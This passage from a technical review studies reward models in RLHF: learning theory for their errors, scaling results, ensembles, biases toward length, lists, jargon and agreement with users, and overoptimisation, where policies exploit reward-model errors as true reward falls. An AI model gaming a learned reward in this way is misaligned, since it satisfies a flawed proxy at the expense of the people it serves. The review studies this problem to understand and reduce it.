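f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

The gradients at the starting weights w₀ act as fixed features, and the kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs. In this regime, only the decay rate of the kernel's eigenvalues matters, not the number of weights. Li and colleagues note that for kernel spaces the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain that appeared in the bounds for Gaussian-process bandits. If the eigenvalues decay fast, the eluder dimension can stay small even in an infinite-dimensional space.

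This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for a single ReLU unit. Dong and colleagues observe that an algorithm based on the kernel of a wide network has a regret bound that depends on an effective dimension. Since no algorithm can solve their hard problems quickly, the effective dimension of those problems must be exponential. The kernel description is useful only if human preferences vary mainly along the kernel's leading directions.

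The greater difficulty is that networks of practical width learn features, so their kernel changes during training. Suppose two responses differ only by the word "not" and have a similarity of 0.99 under the pretrained model. With a fixed kernel, scoring them very differently requires a function with a large norm. Training a network on the labels can move their representations apart, after which the same difference in scores requires a smaller norm. The decay exponent β then depends on the labels, so the pretrained model alone is not enough to calculate it.

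Feature learning can change the amount of data needed by orders of magnitude. *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies kernels that treat all directions alike, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Learning the cubic part of a function with such a kernel takes about d³ samples, where d is the number of input dimensions, or about 450 million samples when d is 768. If the function depends on only one direction, a network that finds that direction has little left to learn. The results on Besov spaces discussed earlier favour networks for a similar reason. Kernel theory may therefore underestimate how quickly reward models learn. It may also underestimate their worst errors, because a network that can sharpen its features can also represent the narrow spikes that a bound on the kernel norm rules out.

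### Fine-tuning as a small search

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so perhaps training searches only a small part of the function class. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) tested this idea by restricting training to a small random subspace of the weights. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough for a RoBERTa model to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's performance at recognising paraphrases.

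If 200 numbers at 16 bits each were also enough for a reward model, the PAC-Bayes bound on its error with 100,000 comparisons would be only 11 percentage points above its training error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to language models after reinforcement learning by compressing the change in their weights. This approach is the most promising explanation of why a model with billions of weights can learn from so few labels, because it measures what fine-tuning adds rather than what the network could represent.

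Compression may also make the model less accurate, and that loss is approximation error. A short description limits how many reward models training could have produced, but it does not make any of them smooth. A small update can still have large effects on unusual responses because it acts through everything the pretrained model has already learned.

### How reward models improve with data and size

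In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

The effect of size is hard to reconcile with measures that count weights, which predict more overfitting in larger models. Better features from larger pretrained models could explain it. The bounds in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* show a similar pattern, with Gemma-2B needing about 28,000 samples to beat random guessing and the much smaller GPT-2 Small needing about 55,000.

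*WorldPM* (2025) extended the range to 72 billion parameters and 15 million preference pairs from public forums. Performance at spotting deceptive answers rose steadily with data and model size. On questions with objective answers, only the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no scaling trend. This could be because annotators disagree with each other, which limits accuracy, or because forum users and the test annotators prefer different things.

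More recent work often measures reward after optimisation instead of held-out accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the datasets covered from two to 1,000 prompts. A formula involving the square root of a logarithm fitted the gains in reward well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. Those gains depend on the optimiser as well as the reward model's error, so they do not provide an exponent to compare with the theory.

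Held-out accuracy does provide one, but only after an assumption about the ceiling. Three doublings at the rate that Stiennon and colleagues found might take a reward model from 66% accuracy with 8,000 comparisons to 69.3% with 64,000. The theory predicts how fast the remaining gap closes, and its size depends on how often even a perfect reward model would disagree with the labels:

| Assumed ceiling | Fitted exponent | Inputs d, if s = 2 |
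|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.31 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 27 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 78 |

The last column is calculated as if the gap in accuracy fell at the classical rate for squared error. Accuracy can improve faster or slower than that, which adds to the uncertainty. Even so, all these exponents are far larger than about 0.005, the exponent that the classical rate gives for 768 inputs and two derivatives. The data are therefore evidence against treating preferences as an arbitrary smooth function of the whole embedding, and are consistent with a much simpler structure.

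Different structures can produce the same exponent, so the exponent alone does not identify the structure. An exponent of 1/3 fits a function with one derivative and four inputs, or one with two derivatives and eight inputs. It is also the exponent for regret in the kernel framework with β = 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance, so a single power law does not describe the whole curve.

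A stronger test would be to predict the exponent before measuring it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) did this for model size in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks and separately measured the intrinsic dimension of the data, d. The loss fell with the number of parameters roughly as their theory predicted, with an exponent of about 4/d. A comparable experiment for reward models would be to estimate the dimension of the embeddings, vary it, and check whether the held-out loss curve changed as predicted. Repeated labels on the same pairs would help estimate the ceiling that label noise puts on performance.

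Success in such an experiment would be good evidence about estimation error but would not show that the labels were right. If annotators favor longer responses, and that bias is as easy to learn as quality, the curve has the same exponent as it would with unbiased annotators.

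## Which errors of reward models in use are random, and which are shared?

Comparing several reward models can help separate random errors from systematic ones, which a learning curve cannot do. If the errors come mostly from having finitely many noisy labels, models trained on fresh samples of labels will be wrong about different responses. Averaging their scores will then remove much of the error, and wide disagreement about a response will suggest that its score is unreliable. Errors that come from habits the annotators share, or from a pretrained language model that every reward model started from, appear in all the models. Averaging does not remove these errors, and comparing scores does not reveal them because the models agree.

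### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose K reward models are each wrong about a response by a random amount with mean zero and variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K],

while the variance among the K scores is v(1 − ρ) on average. Adding models shrinks only the part of the error that they do not share. With v = 1, the standard deviations are:

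| Correlation ρ | Error of the average, 5 models | Error of the average, 100 models | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

When the correlation between the errors of five models is ρ = 0.9, the average of their scores is almost as wrong as any one score, even though the scores lie close together and so look reliable.

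Whether an error counts as shared depends on what the experimenter changes between models. Researchers usually build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Random mistakes in those labels affect every member, so part of the estimation error is shared too. In the extreme case of a linear reward on fixed features, with a small penalty on the weights, every seed gives the same estimate, so the members' errors have a correlation of 1, even though fresh labels would give a different estimate. Agreement between seeds is therefore only weak evidence that an error is systematic.

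### An ensemble with simulated annotators

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of reward models, treating the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label comparisons of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In a second version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

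With best-of-N sampling and N up to 12,500, the ensembles ended with up to about 30% more true reward than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when a quarter were wrong. Conservative ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but plain averaging prevented it only with clean labels. Coste and colleagues point out that one member's large overestimate can raise the average. All five members also learned from the same flipped labels, so some of their errors were probably correlated.

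Disagreement among the five reward models was a useful signal in this experiment. When reinforcement learning maximised their average score, the policy moved towards responses on which the models differed more, and the variance among them grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones.

The statistical view predicts these results, but the labels contained no bias for the models to share, as in the simulations of Sun and colleagues. The remaining systematic error was mainly what the small networks could not represent or had inherited from their common pretrained model.

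### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with different starting weights and different samples of the same text corpus. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. An ordinary test could hardly tell them apart. Differences appeared when one of the models picked the best of 64 summaries:

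| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 2.63 |
| Models with a different pretraining seed | 2.35 |

A summary chosen at random scored 0.67. About 11% of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when the fine-tuning seed changed, and 24% disappeared when the pretraining seed changed too. The other 76% is real improvement, shared error, or a mixture of both, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining seeds.

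Ensembles of five reward models improved on a single model, and they helped more when their members differed in pretraining seed than in fine-tuning seed. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ones from the reference policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same human labels, so its judgments would not reveal any bias in them. A separate language model that was not trained on those labels also favoured the ensembles.

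The theorems about label noise leave out the randomness that comes from the pretraining seed. They usually treat the features as fixed, but here the features depended partly on the seed, and this affected which summary won. Eisenstein and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the model used to train it gave it increasingly higher scores than the other model did. The two models had different label noise but started from the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate the errors.

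Reward models trained from different seeds still shared some errors. A chatbot trained with an ensemble of five reward models, each from a different pretraining seed, gave about half its answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones. Summaries became twice as long, though annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but that all the members extrapolate in the same way far from those data.

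### What an uncertainty estimate can detect

An ensemble is one way to obtain a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from such a distribution p:

r̃ = −τ · log E_p[e^(−r/τ)],

where they set τ to the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. As τ grows, r̃ approaches the average score, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If p is Gaussian with variance σ², r̃ is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2τ).

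Suppose eight members of an ensemble score a response 1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, and the cautious score is 0.18 with τ = 1 and −0.84 with τ = 0.1. (With τ = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score.) If all ten members score the response 1, the cautious score is 1 for every τ, even if the response is terrible. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only as informative as the distribution it starts from. The usual ensemble of five also gives a poor estimate of the spread, since the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% under Gaussian assumptions. Reducing that error to 10% would require 201 models.

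*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty that take less compute: several small networks on top of one frozen language model, several versions of the model with lightweight fine-tuning, random dropout of units, and a Bayesian linear layer. No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the language model's size and whether it had already been tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper did not test any of the methods while training a policy.

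The Bayesian layer is closest to the statistical theory. For a response with feature vector z, its uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all labelled pairs, plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses. The uncertainty is large in directions that the comparisons hardly cover, so it can detect missing coverage. But swapping the labels on any pair leaves H unchanged, so the estimated uncertainty would be the same whether annotators always favoured long answers or never did.

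Good calibration on average does not solve this either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that intervals can contain the true reward at the stated rate overall and still fail for particular inputs. For example, intervals with 90% coverage could contain the true reward for every response except those in one style that makes up a tenth of the data.

### Style and length

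Some tests show directly that errors are biased in one direction. The hard pairs in RM-Bench, a public benchmark, set a better answer in a plain style against a worse one in a more elaborate style. Random errors alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, but not below it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for Gemma reward models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, trained on versions of Skywork, a public preference dataset. Both models got 88% to 89% of the easy pairs right but only about 42% of the hard ones, so tripling the model's size made no difference.

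An earlier Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3% on the hard pairs, and a later one of the same size scored 93.5% after training on 40 million comparisons. The improvement does not show that more labels of the old kind would have worked, because the developers also changed how they selected the data. The base model mattered too, since in the newer series an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.1% and a Llama model of the same size scored 86.5%.

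In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how answer length affects reward models' scores on school mathematics problems. They compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 words, then with the same correct answers padded to about 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance with the unpadded correct answers, but it usually scored the padded ones above the wrong answers. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The direction of the length bias here seems to come from the training data.

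The length bias was also regular enough to remove with a simple correction. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems to find the average difference between the internal states for padded and unpadded answers, then subtracted that direction from the state before the final layer. On a different benchmark, this reduced the older model's rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The correction would not have carried over to other prompts if the errors had been random.

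Agreement with the user was harder to correct. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly, Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the model then favoured the wrong answer:

| Reward model | Agreement with the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% |
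| Older DeBERTa model | 63% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the differences between them come from the base model. The two Llama models have the same base but differ by 27 points, so training matters at least as much. Subtracting a direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always had a drawback, such as reducing agreement with correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correcting for one of several correlated misleading features can shift optimisation pressure to the others.

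Researchers can only test for biases they have thought of, so *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose candidates and refine the promising ones. For each candidate, other language models rewrote responses to add or remove the feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but a separate language model, acting as judge, preferred responses without it. In a leading Skywork model, 10 of 17 final candidates passed a test on new prompts.

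One of these biases was a preference for triple spaces between words on political questions. Wang and colleagues also tested invented details about events that never happened. These raised the reward by 2.5 on average, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 93% chance of winning, but the judge favoured them only 16% of the time. A bias can also depend on the prompt. Lists had almost no effect across a broad mixture of prompts but added 2.3 to the reward on requests for how-to guides. Their method uses only inputs and scores, so it cannot determine whether a bias came from the labels or the base model.

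### Bias in the labels and amplification in training

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models trained on Skywork data, along with 2,500 of the training comparisons. The labels in those comparisons favored structure and jargon before any model was trained on them. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

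The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, and three people voted on each pair. Across five features, preference models disagreed with the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models amplify weak patterns in the data.

Part of that disagreement would arise even without amplification. A reward model that fits the 54.4% figure exactly adds about 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon. Its scores contain no noise, so it ranks the jargon version higher in every pair that is otherwise equal. If three voters each chose jargon 54.4% of the time, a majority would choose it in only 57% of those pairs, and the model would disagree with the majority in the other 43%.

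The bias toward vague answers is better evidence that something besides the labels contributes to the errors. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models disagreed with the voters on more than half of the pairs that tested for this bias. Further training on examples in which the vague answer lost reduced that disagreement by 22.8 percentage points. The networks could evidently represent a less biased reward, so approximation error is probably not the main cause.

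### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models can also differ on questions that the labels barely cover. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one pair with the same developer and preference dataset, the Llama model's top answers were variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma model's were variations of "Love".

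Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities the underlying language models gave to these words, before and after instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. During training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing.

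With a different dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap. A Qwen-based model still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

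A question about the greatest thing ever may have no correct answer, so it is unclear which of these models is wrong. But the labels were the same and the rewards differed, so at least part of each reward came from something other than the annotators.

### Sorting the errors

Inductive bias is a learning procedure's tendency to choose one function over others that fit the labels equally well. With this added to the earlier categories, the findings sort roughly as follows:

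| Finding | Likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds pick different summaries | Estimation error, including chance in pretraining | Same labels, similar accuracy |
| Structured answers score higher | Label bias, or a real preference | Annotators chose them 65.5% of the time |
| Newer models penalise padding | Label bias from data selection | The direction of the bias changed with the data |
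| Vague answers score higher | Inductive bias, at least in part | The labels do not account for it |
| Half of a chatbot's answers become lists | Inductive bias | Lists equally common among preferred and rejected answers |
| "Freedom" or "Love" | Inductive bias from pretraining | Same labels, different base model |
| Invented details and triple spaces | Unknown | Only the scores were available |

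The table has no row for approximation error because none of these experiments isolates it. In the newer Skywork series, accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench rose from 54.8% for the smallest Qwen model to 70.1% for the largest. The smaller networks may have been unable to represent the right reward, but larger pretrained models also start with better features, which could explain the gain too.

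The statistical framing can account for inductive bias. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained function and changes it mainly where the labels carry information, much as ridge regression shrinks an estimate towards zero in directions the data don't cover. This would explain why more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma but did not close it. But smoothness, dimension and the number of labels do not determine the pretrained function's biases, and Christian and colleagues had to examine the base models to find them. The framing can likewise describe label bias but cannot predict its size or direction.

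Estimation error is the only category whose size the theory tries to predict. A larger version of Eisenstein and colleagues' design could measure its share. Researchers would train a reward model for every combination of several label samples, annotator groups, pretraining seeds and base models, then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from each factor. This would still miss errors common to all the annotator groups and base models, because those errors would not vary.

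## Do coverage and regularisation contain the errors during optimisation?

A reward model's errors, whatever their cause, reduce true reward only if optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the model scores too highly. Statisticians have proposed lowering the scores of responses that the data hardly cover. Developers usually rely on a simpler penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

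### Coverage coefficients

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Write θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate from n Bradley-Terry comparisons. With probability 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C depends on the range of the rewards. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the data. This is an ordinary bound on prediction error. To bound the error in the value of a policy π, we multiply it by a coverage coefficient,

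‖f_π − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

Here f_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a baseline vector, and Σ records how much the compared pairs differ in each direction. Suppose a policy differs from the baseline by one unit of a single feature, and only one comparison in 10,000 involves that feature. The coefficient is then 100, so an error of 0.01 on the data allows an error of 1 in the policy's value. (The baseline is there because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.)

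Regret depends on the coverage of two policies. Let J be a policy's true value, Ĵ its estimated value, π* the best policy and π̂ the chosen one. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The left bracket is the amount by which the estimate underrates the best policy, and good coverage of that policy keeps it small. The right bracket is the amount by which the estimate overrates π̂. Any policy that the data overestimates by enough might be chosen, so the plug-in policy is sure to perform well only if the data cover every candidate policy.

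### A lucky estimate and a lower confidence bound

Suppose a developer must choose between responses A and B, and annotators have compared each with a standard answer whose reward is 0. A is better than the standard answer and B is not, but annotators have compared B with it only four times.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 |
| Comparisons with the standard answer | 1,000 | 4 |
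| Wins | 731 | 3 |
| Estimated reward | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Standard error | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors | 0.86 | −1.21 |

The plug-in policy picks B and loses 1 in true reward. This outcome is fairly common, since B wins at least three of its four comparisons in 31% of datasets. A policy that maximises the lower confidence bound in the last row picks A. If B wins all four comparisons, its estimated reward is infinite, but an exact 95% interval extends down to −0.42, so the lower-bound policy again picks A.

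More labels for A would not help. If B had only one comparison, it would win half the time, and the plug-in policy would lose 0.5 on average however many comparisons A had. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example with four responses and prove that the plug-in policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1.

Their remedy, pessimism, scores each policy by its lowest value over a confidence set around θ̂. If the set contains θ*, no policy's estimate exceeds its true value, so the right bracket above cannot be positive. Regret is then at most a constant times √(d/n) times the coverage coefficient of the best policy alone. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate.

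Caution leads to worse choices when the rare response is the better one. If B's true reward were 2, the cautious policy would still pick A until B had won about 11 comparisons without a loss.

### Pessimism for general reward classes

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to any reward class with a finite bracketing number. Its algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then picks the policy with the largest advantage over a reference distribution in the worst case across these functions.

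The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between two errors of the same reward function, taken over all functions in the class. The numerator is the function's average error on the gap between the target policy and the reference, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on the training pairs. For an unrestricted class, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest probability ratio between the target policy and the policy that produced the data. If the target policy is 10,000 times as likely as the data policy to write some response, the coefficient can reach 100, and the guarantee then requires 10,000 times as many labels as it would with a coefficient of 1. A restricted class can have a much smaller coefficient, because errors on rare responses then also show up on common ones.

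Good coverage of individual tokens does not guarantee good coverage of whole sequences. A policy that is twice as likely as the data policy to choose each of 20 tokens is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people judge whole sequences, regret can stay above a positive constant however many labels are collected, even with good coverage of each step.

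If the reference distribution is the policy that produced the data, that policy's coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the old one. Pessimism protects against having too few labels, but it doesn't protect against biased labels, because the theorem assumes that the true reward lies in the class and that the choice model is right. If annotators all favour longer answers, the confidence set shrinks around a reward that combines quality and length, and eventually excludes the true reward.

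Finding the pessimistic policy is also computationally hard in general, and developers of large networks have to approximate it. The conservative ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested are one such approximation.

### The 2022 experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward still rises but the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard way to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response it scored higher. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

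They measured how far the policy had moved by d, here the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy. The true reward followed a different curve for each method of optimisation:

| Method | Gain in true reward | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) |

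The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and setting the slope to zero gives the columns for the peak. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models raised the peak true reward, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, although less regularly. Four passes through the same comparisons did no better than one, while one pass through four times as many comparisons did substantially better. We would expect this if much of the error came from having too few labels. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better at the start, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

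The fall in true reward is informative in itself. Suppose true rewards are Gaussian, and the reward model adds independent Gaussian noise with the same variance for every response. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then rises by

Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(noise))

for each unit of learned reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, however hard we optimise. Noise of this simple kind therefore makes the learned reward too optimistic but never makes the true reward fall. The observed decline requires some other pattern of errors. Uneven coverage is one candidate, because it makes the noise larger for rare responses, as with response B above.

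*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth, this curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not single out one formula. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

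### Newer models and repeated labelling

If poor coverage causes the decline, new labels on the optimised policy's responses should reduce it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A model with 7 billion parameters served as the ground truth.

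After one round, the true reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training on the pooled data from all rounds worked best, but it also used four times as many labels. Reward models trained only on the latest round, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, had no more data than the first reward model and still avoided the collapse, so where the labels fell mattered as well as how many there were.

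Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy worked most reliably. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. New labels can correct the reward model but may still leave in place what the policy has already learned.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons, M. Its theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. A learner knows nothing about responses that no comparison includes, and M comparisons include at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of these suit the current prompt, the learner can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. A limit K on the divergence restricts the choice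 in a similar way, and together they give

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, increasing the divergence beyond about 7.6 nats cannot raise this limit. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about n = 5,400. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the threshold by only 2.3 nats.

In the experiments with the smallest reward model, exact labels and best-of-n sampling, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%.

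The theory behind this result lets similar responses share information only through p, which makes the result awkward for the nonparametric view. But all four formulas grow without limit, whereas the statistical bounds suggest that the gain should approach a ceiling at a power-law rate. The paper did not fit a curve of that kind, so its data may be compatible with both accounts.

### When the penalty is enough

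Developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, to stop it from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the penalty acted only like early stopping. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not change the true reward at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

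Theory gives the penalty a larger role. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can use the plain estimate, without pessimism, if the objective includes the penalty. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula for the optimal policy then implies

e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/τ)

for every policy that could be optimal. No candidate can concentrate on responses that the reference policy almost never writes, so samples from the reference policy cover all the candidates to some degree.

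The penalty also makes the optimal policy change gradually as the estimated reward changes. Regret is therefore proportional to the squared error of the estimate, and the number of labels needed for a regret of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In the online version, where the learner collects new comparisons as it goes, total regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

In the earlier calculation with τ = 0.1, a bad response with a reference probability of one in a million needed a score of only 2.4 to appear half the time. If scores cannot exceed 1, it can appear at most 2.2% of the time.

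The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty weight τ gets smaller. The online bound contains the factor e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. With a large τ the bound is good, but the target is easier to meet. Regret here includes the penalty, and the best penalised policy stays close to the reference. Wu and colleagues also assume that the true preferences lie in the learner's class.

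### When the penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy.

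Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average learned reward rises by about 20 for any large t. Its divergence from the reference policy is about 0.01 nats for t = 10,000 and less than 0.0002 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, raising that probability to 10/t would produce a divergence of about 10 nats for any large t.

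If errors produce those extreme scores, true reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves like the old one almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

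The two analyses make different assumptions about extreme scores. Wu and colleagues assume the reward is bounded, which rules out heavy tails. The formula for the optimal penalised policy requires the average of e^(r̂/τ) under the reference policy to be finite. For a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite, so there is no optimal penalised policy for a greedy learner to approximate.

A developer can remove heavy tails by clipping the scores, but the resulting limit on the probability ratio is useful only if the score range is small compared with τ. If scores run from 0 to 10 and τ = 0.1, the limit is e^100, which is too large to matter in practice. Clipping also doesn't correct moderate errors on common responses, such as a length bonus.

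Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian. An outlier made its scores on 30,000 random token sequences harder to interpret, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

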